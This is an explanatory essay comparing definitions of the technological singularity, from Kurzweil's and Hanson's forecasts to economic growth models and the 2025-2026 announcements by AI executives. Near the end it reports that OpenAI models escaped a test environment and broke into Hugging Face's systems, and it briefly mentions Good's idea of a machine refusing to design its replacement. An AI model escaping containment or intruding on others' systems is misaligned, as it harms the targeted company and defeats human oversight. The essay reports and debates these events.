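Kurzweil rates himself much higher. Armstrong cites two of Kurzweil's tallies for 2009, 102 correct out of 108 (94 per cent) and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent). Part of the difference comes from how each man counts. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and a grader who marked the first false and the second true remarked that the second seemed trivial. Vague wording also contributes. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* says the predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable", citing his claim that computers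 would disappear by 2010. That was literally false, but it could be read loosely to mean only that devices would get smaller.

Kurzweil's worst predictions for 2019 were about virtual reality. He expected phone calls with three-dimensional images realistic enough to fool people about who was in the room, and artificial touch that felt completely real. One commenter on Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had consistently overestimated progress in hardware and biology but had predicted software better. For example, nanotube chips had not replaced silicon by 2020, but neural networks were widely used and speech recognition worked.

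Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was far better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific. But there is no good measure of chance here, because nobody asked other forecasters the same questions in 1999. Many of the predictions also depend on cheaper chips, so their outcomes are partly linked. The record supports Kurzweil's general claim that computing would keep improving and spread into everyday life, but gives much less support to his dates, which were usually too early. The forecast for 2029 is still unresolved, and it looks far less eccentric in 2026 than it did in 1999.

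### The religious reading

Kurzweil promises an end to death, a transformed humanity and a universe that wakes up, and many readers have compared these promises to religion. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* calls his followers a cult and the singularity the "rapture of the geeks". The biologist P. Z. Myers, quoted in *I, Robot*, calls it "New Age spiritualism". Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison systematically in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec repeat the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a new world replaces a corrupt one and believers receive perfected bodies. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared the hope of surviving death as software with religious hopes of an afterlife.

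In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that evolution moves towards people's conception of God without ever reaching it, and he called freeing the mind from its biological limits "an essential spiritual quest". He added that these remarks concerned where the trends lead, and that his predictions rested on the trends themselves.

That defence is sound but limited. A promise can resemble religion and still be fulfilled, as when cataract surgery gives blind people the sight that Scripture promises. The resemblance therefore doesn't settle whether $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in 2045, or what would happen if it did. Geraci's comparison is more useful for explaining why the forecast appeals to people, including Kurzweil himself. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so he has a personal reason to hope that the date is no later.

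## Hanson's singularities as changes in the rate of economic growth

Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, looked for sudden rises in the growth rate of the world economy, whereas Kurzweil placed his singularity at a level he chose on a smooth curve. Hanson's 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, defines a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" followed by uneven and very rapid change, and nothing in his theory becomes infinite. By this definition there have been at least two singularities already, when farming overtook foraging and when industry overtook farming.

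### Three growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits a series of growth modes to estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so Hanson used figures that the economic historian Bradford DeLong had derived from population estimates. As in Kremer's model, the assumption is that extra output increases the population while most people live near subsistence.

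The foraging growth rate comes from two population figures, roughly 10,000 protohumans about two million years ago and about 4 million people when farming began. This 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, or about one every 230,000 years. At that rate, 4 million foragers would add only about a dozen people a year, so this rate can only be an average over long rises and falls. Farming populations then doubled about every 900 years, and in the last few centuries the doubling time of world output fell to about 15 years.

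| Growth mode | Doubling time, 2008 article | Doubling time, 2000 paper, simple sum | Doubling time, 2000 paper, preferred formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 900 years | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | – | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode, by extrapolation | 3 weeks to 3 months | 3 weeks to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

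The two columns from 2000 use the same data but different formulas. In the simple sum, world output is the total of several exponentials, one for each mode, so a faster mode starts small and eventually outgrows the rest. The growth rate in such a sum changes too sharply to match the industrial revolution. To get a good fit, Hanson had to add a mode with a 58-year doubling time, which he found hard to interpret.

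His preferred formula lets the speed of each switch vary. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the simple sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and a value close to 0 makes it very gradual. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers and foragers competing for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. Better farming released workers for factories, and factories supplied farms with machines.

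### Extrapolating to a fourth mode

The forecast takes three steps:

1. Going from foraging to farming cut the doubling time from 250,000 years to 900, a factor of about 280. Hanson rounds this to 250.
2. Going from farming to industry cut it from 900 years to 15, a factor of 60.
3. If the next change speeds up growth by a similar factor, 15 years becomes three months (dividing by 60) or about three weeks (dividing by 250).

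An economy that doubled every three months would be 16 times as large after a year, and one that doubled every three weeks would be about 100,000 times as large. Hanson's 2008 article puts the new doubling time at a week to a month, which doesn't follow from a 15-year doubling time but roughly fits the 6.3 years of his preferred formula.

Hanson estimated when this might happen by counting how many times the economy doubled in each era. In the 2008 article, he counted nine doublings under foraging, seven under farming, and ten so far under industry, so a change seems overdue. He also compared industry with the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, which went through about 16 doublings. If industry lasts for as many doublings, the change would come in about 2075.

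Hanson grew more cautious about his conclusion. In the May 2000 version, he wrote that it seemed hard to avoid expecting a dramatic change within a century. In the abstract of the final version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode with a doubling time of days.

### Two transitions and a reconstructed past

"Weakly" is about right, because there are only two transitions to extrapolate from and their speed-ups differ by a factor of four. Including the brain-growth era adds a third, but this requires treating growth in the size of the largest animal brain as an earlier stage of the same process as growth in world output.

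The choice of formula matters even more. Hanson's two formulas fit the record almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent. The simple sum allows the next doubling time to be as long as four years, because its unnamed mode splits the industrial speed-up into a factor of about 15 followed by a factor of about 4. Doubling every four years means growing 19 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary but far slower than doubling every fortnight.

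Only two of the 54 data points in the series are for dates before 10,000 BCE, so the whole foraging mode depends on two population estimates inferred largely from genetics. Garfinkel's complaint about guesswork in ancient figures applies here as much as to the smooth hyperbola, although the hyperbola fit worse in Hanson's comparison, with an average error of 10 per cent and an infinite output in 2004.

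Roodman, who prefers the hyperbola, objects that Hanson's model, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every economic revolution already existed two million years ago, because an exponential never starts from zero. If industry doubles every 15 years and overtook the older modes in about 1903, then in the year 1 it was about 10³⁸ times smaller than in 1903, equivalent to far less than a second of one person's work. One possible answer, found in Hanson's paper, is that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density. But then the threshold explains the timing, and the model doesn't explain where it lies.

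Hanson tested his formulas by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting the next century. The simple sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred formula predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial takeover in about 2060 instead of 2020. Because industry was already well established by 1900, the test shows that the simple sum could project an existing growth mode, but not that it could have predicted the arrival of a new one.

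The years since 2000 provide another test of the preferred formula, and it fits them poorly. It implies that world growth should have reached about 5.5 per cent a year by 2020 and would later rise to 11 or 12 per cent. Actual growth has been between 3 and 4 per cent in most years.

The assumption that industry has a steady doubling time is open to doubt. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence, across countries and periods, that total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital cannot explain, rises by a steady amount rather than a steady percentage. A gain of 2 is growth of 2 per cent when productivity is 100, but only 1 per cent when it is 200. If that pattern holds, productivity growth tends to slow down within a mode, and any acceleration has to come from a break in the pattern.

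### Workers that can be copied

The pattern alone does not explain why growth should speed up again, so Hanson looked for an innovation large enough to cause it. He ruled out improvements in any single industry because, in rich countries, farming, mining, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of the economy. Even very advanced nanotechnology would mostly make factories cheaper, and manufacturing accounted for less than 10 per cent of US output. Wages, however, make up about two-thirds of income, so anything that could replace human labour would affect almost the whole economy at once.

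In 2008 Hanson thought the most likely way to get machine workers within a century was to scan a human brain and simulate it in a computer. The first simulation might cost billions of dollars, the first copy of it millions, and the millionth copy a few thousand. He gave three reasons why the economy would then grow much faster. Making a machine worker takes far less time than raising and educating a person. Computers get cheaper faster than the economy grows, so labour would get cheaper at that rate. And faster growth would lead to more spending on improving computers. Unlike Good's intelligence explosion, Hanson's singularity does not require machines more intelligent than people.

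Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries without any such acceleration. To explain why this time would differ, Hanson pictured all tasks as a landscape, with the tasks people do best on the highest ground and the tasks machines do best under water. As machines improve, the water rises. So far machines have displaced fairly few workers and mostly raised the incomes of the others, whose tasks became worth more. But if much of the remaining land is a plateau, a small further rise could flood nearly all of it. Wages might then fall too low for most people to live on, while the wealth of those who own land and machines grew as fast as the economy.

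Whether machines become competitive at most jobs at about the same time depends on how they are made. A simulated brain would probably do so, because it would have roughly the same mix of strengths as a person. AI companies have since trained systems whose abilities are more uneven. These systems write software better than most people but cannot bathe a hospital patient. Hanson's point about cheap copies still applies to them, but his argument that machines would suddenly take over most jobs is weaker, because they can take over office work long before construction or nursing.

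### Transformative AI and growth of 30 per cent a year

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, brought the same historical comparison into AI research funding. In 2016 he defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not specify a rate of economic growth. It is based on AI's effects, so a collection of fairly narrow systems could qualify, but a very capable system that nobody used would not.

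In a 2021 report for the same organisation, Tom Davidson asked whether AI could cause "explosive" growth, meaning that world output grows by at least 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30 per cent, output doubles every 2.6 years. This is much slower than Hanson's next mode, but no large economy has sustained anything close to it.

Davidson argues that machines able to do people's work, including research, would restore Kremer's feedback between output and invention. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in a 2023 review of the arguments, added that the machine workforce could grow very quickly. Its growth rate depends heavily on the price of the hardware. If a machine worker costs as much as it produces in a year, and its owners reinvest half of what it earns, the workforce grows by 50 per cent a year, before wear and tear. If the machine costs ten years' output, the workforce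 grows by only 5 per cent a year.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones raised the best-known objection, arguing that growth depends on tasks that are essential but hard to improve. As machines make some things very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the tasks that improve slowly come to dominate the economy. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. When it is below 1, tasks are mostly needed together, like the roof and foundation of a house.

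This bottleneck is strong when the elasticity is 0.5. If machines did half of all work for free, output would quadruple and then stop rising. The free work would double it, and the displaced workers would double it again by moving to the remaining tasks. Output would rise 100-fold if machines did 90 per cent of the work for free, and 10,000-fold if they did 99 per cent. The limit set by human labour would disappear only at 100 per cent.

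A bottleneck therefore limits how far output can rise without determining how fast it gets there. If automation went from zero to 90 per cent over twenty years, the 100-fold rise in output would mean growth of about 26 per cent a year, close to Davidson's threshold. That calculation is generous because it treats machines as free and ignores shortages of energy, materials and land. But it shows that people who stress bottlenecks and people who expect explosive growth may partly be disagreeing about how quickly and completely firms will automate.

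Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including bottlenecks, regulation and the difficulty of controlling AI systems. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. US income per head has doubled about every 35 years for a century, even as electricity, cars and computers spread, which is evidence against explosive growth. But none of those inventions could do nearly every job, so the record is weaker evidence about machines that could.

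Most forecasters do not expect explosive economic growth soon. In March 2026, Tetlock (2026) and co-authors at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and elsewhere published forecasts from economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US growth of 2.5 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in standard medium-run forecasts.

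### Nordhaus's search for early signs

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015), the economist William Nordhaus investigated whether an acceleration was already on its way. He defined the singularity as a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. In his model, this depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper. The fastest-improving part of the economy then becomes the largest, and overall growth speeds up. If the elasticity is below 1, the slower-improving parts hold growth back, as in the bottleneck argument.

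In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson describes a typical simulation by Nordhaus. Nordhaus holds labour constant, sets the elasticity at 1.25 and lets technology make capital 10 per cent more productive each year. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

Nordhaus derived six predictions for what economic statistics should show if a singularity were approaching. On the best estimates, four of the six trends ran in the opposite direction. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing down instead of speeding up. Another prediction is that capital's share of income should approach 100 per cent. In the United States, labour's share fell by only a little over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980. At that pace, the remaining 60 points would take more than five centuries to disappear. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we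 approaching the singularity?*, gives his conclusion as no singularity before 2100. Nordhaus published the final version of his paper in 2021, before the present generation of AI systems.

Nordhaus's tests are better at showing that no acceleration was under way than at ruling one out for the rest of the century. In an illustration from 2000, Hanson imagined a new mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks that first becomes noticeable in 2041. That year it raises the growth rate by 6 per cent of its previous value, for instance from 4 to 4.24 per cent. The year before, the effect is less than a fifteenth as large, so anyone running the tests in the 2030s would have found no acceleration. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

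### What $44 trillion would mean

On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Bangkok and printed the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). Asianet Newsable reported that he cited an extreme scenario in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, and called this a rise of nearly 50 per cent in four years.

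The rise is in fact 43 per cent, because 44 divided by 30.77 is 1.43. Over four years, that is about 9 per cent a year, which would double the economy in nearly eight years. Inflation does not account for the rise, because Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the figure as $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices, and $30.77 trillion is about what the US economy produced in 2025.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the technical report behind the scenario, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) have growth accelerating to 15.4 per cent in the final year, fast enough to double output every four and a half years. Without AI they assume 2 per cent, so this would be nearly an eightfold speed-up. But 15.4 per cent is only half of Davidson's threshold, and the US economy grew slightly faster than 15.4 per cent a year from 1941 to 1943, during the Second World War. The speed-up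 is also far smaller than the 60-fold change that Hanson found in the industrial revolution. Under Hanson's preferred formula, ordinary industrial growth would eventually double world output every 6.3 years, which is not much slower than the rate in the scenario's final year.

In this scenario, Korinek and colleagues assume that by 2030 AI does 30 per cent of tasks in the economy and more than doubles productivity on them. They also assume that AI does nine-tenths of those tasks without a human worker and creates no new tasks for people. Output is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent, so total wages hardly change. The scenario leaves out advanced robots. Faster research adds well under 1 per cent to productivity, because research still has to wait for physical work. The model cannot produce a singularity of the kind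 Aghion, Jones and Jones described, and Korinek and colleagues call its estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

They attach no probability to any of their scenarios. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) cites an essay co-written by one of those reviewers, Ben Moll, among the doubts about such rapid growth. Anthropic also sells the technology. In a 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, Clark himself predicted more modest growth of 3 to 5 per cent because the physical world is hard to change quickly.

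In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Anton Korinek says it will become clear in the next year or two how fast AI's abilities, use and effects on productivity are growing. The effect on output may take longer to appear, since almost all the difference between his scenarios comes after 2027, and a recession or another shock could hide the early signs.

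## Whether the definitions describe the same event

In his Bangkok lecture, Clark also told an audience of economists and bankers that the singularity had already begun. Nobody can check that claim without choosing a definition, because the five in use differ on what has to change, when it will change and what people would see if it did.

| Definition | What changes | Date | Needs superintelligence? | Can people predict what follows? | What would confirm it |
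|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-time singularity (von Foerster) | A measured quantity, such as world population | Late 2026, give or take 5.5 years | No | Only until the formula fails | A doubling time that shrinks in step with the years remaining |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | The intelligence of machines | None that follows from the argument | Yes | The definition leaves this open | AI research that speeds up without more staff or chips, and then machines far beyond people |
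| Limit of prediction (Vinge) | How far ahead people can see | Between 2005 and 2030 | Yes | No | Superhuman minds making the main decisions, and forecasts failing where similar ones used to work |
| Outcome of exponential trends (Kurzweil) | Computing power, and the people who merge with it | 2045 | Yes, partly human | Yes, in outline | $1,000 buying 10²⁶ calculations per second, and people using them to extend their own minds |
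| New growth mode (Hanson) | The growth rate of the world economy | About 2075, on one count | No | The growth rate, but little else | World output doubling within months |

At least two of the definitions differ in every column of the table. World population stopped following von Foerster's curve decades ago, so a finite-time singularity can now apply only to some other quantity, such as world output in Roodman's model. The other four definitions describe things that could still happen.

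### Three schools and nine meanings

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussions of his day into three schools. He gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it.

- **Accelerating change**, which he associates with Kurzweil. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and forecasters can therefore date new technologies fairly precisely.
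- **The event horizon**, which he associates with Vinge. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable.
- **The intelligence explosion**, which he associates with Good and himself. The core claim is that more intelligent minds can use their intelligence to make themselves more intelligent still. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and that this produces superintelligence before it reaches any physical limit.

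Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099, as Kurzweil did. The forecaster claims to know what superhuman minds will do, which the strong event-horizon claim rules out. The forecaster also assumes that those minds will improve computers no faster than human engineers did, which contradicts the strong explosion claim.

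The second conflict can be large. Suppose computing power doubles every year until machines take over chip design in 2029, and each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. The sixteen doublings that would have taken until 2045 at the old rate would all happen within two years. Kurzweil expects human-level machines in 2029, so he needs to explain why they would not push growth above his curve during the next sixteen years.

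The event horizon and intelligence explosion definitions conflict, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. Anyone who says that a superhuman machine will keep designing better machines until it reaches physical limits is predicting its behaviour. Good saw that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement. If superhuman minds were absolutely unpredictable, nobody could count on an explosion continuing past the first one.

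Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. Five of them roughly match the table above: infinite progress, intelligence explosion, prediction horizon, accelerating change, and a phase transition to a new form of organisation. The other four are:

- self-improving technology, in which better tools help people make better tools, with or without AI
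- the emergence of superintelligence, by any route and at any speed
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection brings growing rewards until the whole system becomes unstable
- an inflection point, at which change is at its fastest and begins to slow down.

Sandberg labelled each model with the meanings of "singularity" it involves, and most models needed more than one. Hanson's growth modes, for example, combine accelerating change, a phase transition and an inflection point. Sandberg also found writers confused about whether the important thing was a single moment, its uniqueness in history, the process leading through it or the long trend. Few people, if any, believe in infinite progress, the meaning the word most suggests.

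The inflection point is nearly the reverse of what most people mean by a singularity. Sandberg cites a study by D. J. LePoire, who fitted S-curves to the history of physics and put the midpoint in 1925. By this definition, physics had its singularity before anyone had built an electronic computer. Yudkowsky knew this definition but refused to call it a school of thought, because it identified a point on a curve without any argument about why the point matters or what follows from it.

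### Eden's three features

Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a think tank, began studying the singularity because he could not tell what its critics were attacking. Accounts differed on its causes, consequences and timescale, whether it was an event or a period, whether there had been others, and whether the superintelligence would be a machine or an enhanced human. Eden (2016) wrote in *The Singularity Controversy* that the absence of agreement on such basic questions "casts doubt whether the notion of *singularity* is at all coherent".

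After almost a decade of work on the question, he became more optimistic and concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues had earlier left superintelligence out of their definition in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012) because they thought it was implied.

Hanson's theory does not fit this conclusion well. Eden lists him among the people who developed the idea, but Hanson's economy takes off when owners can copy workers of ordinary human ability, so it needs no superintelligence. Kurzweil is a difficult case too, because he denies that there is any mathematical discontinuity. But Eden uses "discontinuity" to mean a turning point in history, which may take hours or decades. Kurzweil's singularity meets that definition. His 2005 book, quoted in Transpolitica's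 *What is the Singularity?*, describes a "future period" of change so rapid that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". However, if a turning point can last for decades, "discontinuity" covers a slow change of state as well as a sudden break.

Thorstad describes the turning point differently, as a discontinuity beyond which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents. People could still predict the future quite well after that point if the agents were reliable. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden treats as a serious critic, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, the next step need not matter more than the earlier steps towards complex systems.

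Eden also warns that people use "singularity" for two opposite prospects. In one, machines become superintelligent and may threaten human existence. In the other, people enhance themselves and escape disease and ageing. Two people who agree on all three features could still disagree about whether to welcome the singularity because they imagine different superintelligences.

### Which pairs can hold together

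Good's intelligence explosion and Hanson's growth mode could happen together. AI systems might take over their own research in the 2030s and become far more able than people. Companies would then run millions of copies of them in offices, laboratories and automated factories, and world output would double every few months. But either could happen alone. Hanson's scanned brains could speed up the economy without becoming more able than the people they were copied from. And an explosion inside a few AI companies might leave growth almost unchanged for years if firms still had to wait for power stations, building permits and medical trials.

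Vinge's limit of prediction also fits with Good's explosion, and Vinge expected both, but the limit does not depend on an explosion. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. Suppose it starts at zero and gains one point a year, and nearly all people score between 95 and 105. The machines look hopeless for the first 95 years, then overtake almost everybody in the next ten. Observers would report a sudden breakthrough and might soon be unable to foresee the machines' decisions, although the pace of improvement had never changed.

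Kurzweil and Hanson can both be right only if they are describing different quantities, because Kurzweil's curve follows one rule throughout, while Hanson requires a break from the earlier trend. For example, the price of computing could keep falling smoothly until machines became cheaper than people for most jobs, and economic growth could then speed up suddenly.

The hyperbola is harder to combine with the other theories. Under Kurzweil's double exponential, computing power is finite at every date, so it can't also follow a curve that reaches infinity in a given year. Roodman and Hanson likewise fit incompatible curves to the same history of world output. Hanson will be right if output keeps doubling about every fifteen years until 2070 and then suddenly starts doubling every month. A gradual fall in the doubling time, to twelve years, then eight, then five, would favor the hyperbola.

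Vinge's strong claim conflicts with any detailed forecast of life after the singularity. If the world of 2099 turns out as Kurzweil described it, people in 2001 could predict what lay beyond the supposed limit. Vinge later defended a weaker claim, that progress would become harder to understand. This claim is compatible with Hanson's forecast, because a forecaster might correctly predict that output will double every month without being able to name one product.

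### Why some researchers avoid the word

Bostrom used "singularity" in the 1998 debate but dropped it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* because he thought writers had used it in too many senses and it had picked up utopian associations unrelated to his argument. He preferred "intelligence explosion" for the process and "superintelligence" for the level of ability that might result. AISafety.info, which explains AI safety to newcomers, says that AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, no longer use "singularity" much, and that people have used it inconsistently. The transhumanist Michael Anissimov complained that competing interpretations had left the word without any useful meaning, according to Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism*.

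The name has also made the idea too easy to dismiss. Sandberg points out that many people assume a technological singularity must involve an infinite quantity and reject it as physically impossible, although most versions do not involve one.

Narrower terms let people discuss a risk without settling whether it is the singularity. In July 2026, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies signed a statement asking governments to prepare ways to slow AI development. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* says they wanted these ready in case automated AI research begins to compound faster than institutions can track. That condition concerns one process, and governments could look for evidence of it.

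### The announcements of 2025 and 2026

AI executives adopted the word as many researchers were abandoning it. In January 2025 Altman posted "near the singularity; unclear which side". That June, in his essay "The Gentle Singularity", he claimed that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had begun. His evidence included the use of AI tools to speed up AI research. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but added that it "isn't the same thing as an AI system completely autonomously updating its own code".

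Altman's essay describes one smooth exponential that looks vertical to people facing forward and flat to people looking back. This is Kurzweil's picture, with Vinge's event horizon added to it. The two are hard to reconcile, because Altman also forecast what AI systems would be able to do over the next few years, and on Vinge's account nobody could see beyond the horizon.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was the most cautious of the speakers of 2026 and treated the singularity as still to come. On 20 May, after Google's annual developer conference, he said that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". Shivam reports that Hassabis described the progress of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal.

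Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July, without defining the term or giving evidence. He had made the same claim in January. On 25 July, Altman told the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* adds that Altman had expected this moment for years and thought it would probably be good for the world. Shivam calls Altman's podcast remark broader than anything in the 2025 essay.

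In a letter to investors in August, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and a third executive, William Gaybrick, wrote that they regarded 1 January 2026 as the beginning of the singularity and had been running the company accordingly. Patrick Collison had already opened a conference on 29 April by calling that date "day 119 of the singularity". The three executives conceded that the term was vague and perhaps overused, but justified it by a shift in long-term trends, including a sharp rise in the rate at which people were founding companies. The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026) takes them to mean an economic turning point, not the arrival of a superintelligence.

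That puts the Collisons closest to Hanson, but Hanson's definition requires the world economy to grow much faster, and people can found many more companies without producing much more. Stripe's revenue rose 41 per cent in the first half of the year, but the share from AI and cryptocurrency companies more than doubled, so part of the rise came from supplying companies during an AI boom. Trends of this kind rarely change on a particular day, and 1 January was probably a convenient date to start counting from.

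Clark gave the fullest argument, and he did define the word. By a singularity he means that AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. He quoted Vinge's 1993 paper on the progress that follows when "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", and on a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His evidence came from research in 2026:

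- In mathematics, people had used AI to propose solutions to long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, for which there is a million-dollar prize, and the Jacobian conjecture. In many cases AI systems supplied the central insight.
- In biology, researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find candidate drugs, and drugs designed largely by AI were in clinical trials.
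- In robotics, AI systems were increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment by themselves, which could speed up experiments on materials such as those in batteries.

He thought it especially significant that one underlying technology had produced all of these. Asianet Newsable reports that he expected a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, and the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, which support better AI. He also asked what it would mean to run hundreds or thousands of copies of himself at once, a question close to Hanson's argument about workers that owners can copy.

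These results are good evidence that AI now contributes to serious research. But they fall short of the world Vinge described in the passages Clark quoted, where superhuman minds drive progress. KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026) reports that at a panel discussion the day before the lecture, Clark spoke of "the literal superintelligence I work on at my day job". Yet the clearest comparison in the lecture is that AI systems write software better than the vast majority of engineers, which is one field and not nearly every field. He also placed most of the speed-up he described in "the coming years". And he cited an economic model of US output in 2030, the kind of tool that Vinge said people would have to discard.

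### Scoring the claims

Musk, Altman, the Collisons and Clark all said that the singularity had begun, so under any one definition their claims are either all true or all false, whatever evidence each offered. Hassabis said only that it was near.

| Definition | "It has begun" | "It is near" |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-time singularity | False for population | False for population |
| Intelligence explosion | Not met: people still direct most AI research | Possible, if machines can soon do most of it |
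| Limit of prediction | Not met: people still make the main decisions | Possible, with Vinge's deadline at the end of 2030 |
| Outcome of exponential trends | Not met: nobody has merged with a machine as Kurzweil describes | Nineteen years away, on Kurzweil's own date |
| New growth mode | Not met: the world economy grows at roughly its usual rate | Possible, but the growth figures show no sign of it |

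The announcements are easier to support under a looser definition. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) summarises how Silicon Valley's leaders see the singularity, as a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. There is some evidence for this. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that an AI agent can complete at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Shivam gives METR's estimates as about four minutes for a leading model of March 2024 and about twelve hours by early 2026. This doubling roughly every three months fits Altman's phrase "one crazy exponential".

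But "keeping up" has no agreed measure, and this looser meaning adds little to Yudkowsky's core claim about accelerating change except to name AI as the cause. Henry Adams already felt unable to keep up with the technology of 1904.

### Disputes about the word, and one about the facts

*Business Insider* asked several researchers about Altman's remark, and most rejected it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said he didn't believe the threshold had been met and thought Altman didn't either. He pointed out that Altman had given March 2028 as the date by which AI could do a "significant fraction" of his company's research. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Both men were applying something like Good's definition. Altman could accept everything they said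 about current systems and still use "singularity" for the smooth curve in his essay.

Bostrom's reply is even closer to Altman's position. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, and Altman had called it "larval". The two descriptions are almost the same, but only Altman announced a singularity. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March that AI with general human-level ability had effectively arrived. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he later dismissed talk of a singularity as speculative and "made up". He can consistently hold both views because human-level ability need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

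Bostrom also compared the singularity to a fall into a black hole, in which people would cross the event horizon while "everything still seems the same as before". If the singularity is a point of no return, people may be able to date it only in hindsight. This is less of a problem for Good's or Hanson's definition, because people can measure the pace of AI research and the growth of the economy as they happen.

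In July 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the singularity. His article *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* tests several definitions and finds that none fits. People had not merged with machines, could still predict some way ahead, and could still switch AI off. For Good's definition, Marcus used ten tasks from an earlier bet. A machine as good as the best humans should manage all ten, but he judged that AI at the time could do at most two. He thought Hassabis's "foothills" was a safer claim, and he doubted that later generations would ever call a single moment the singularity.

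Of those *Business Insider* asked, only James Barrat, a writer who has warned about advanced AI for years, agreed with Altman. That July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Barrat took this as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". Marcus drew the opposite conclusion, because OpenAI's staff had started the test and weakened the safeguards, and a physical firewall would have stopped the models.

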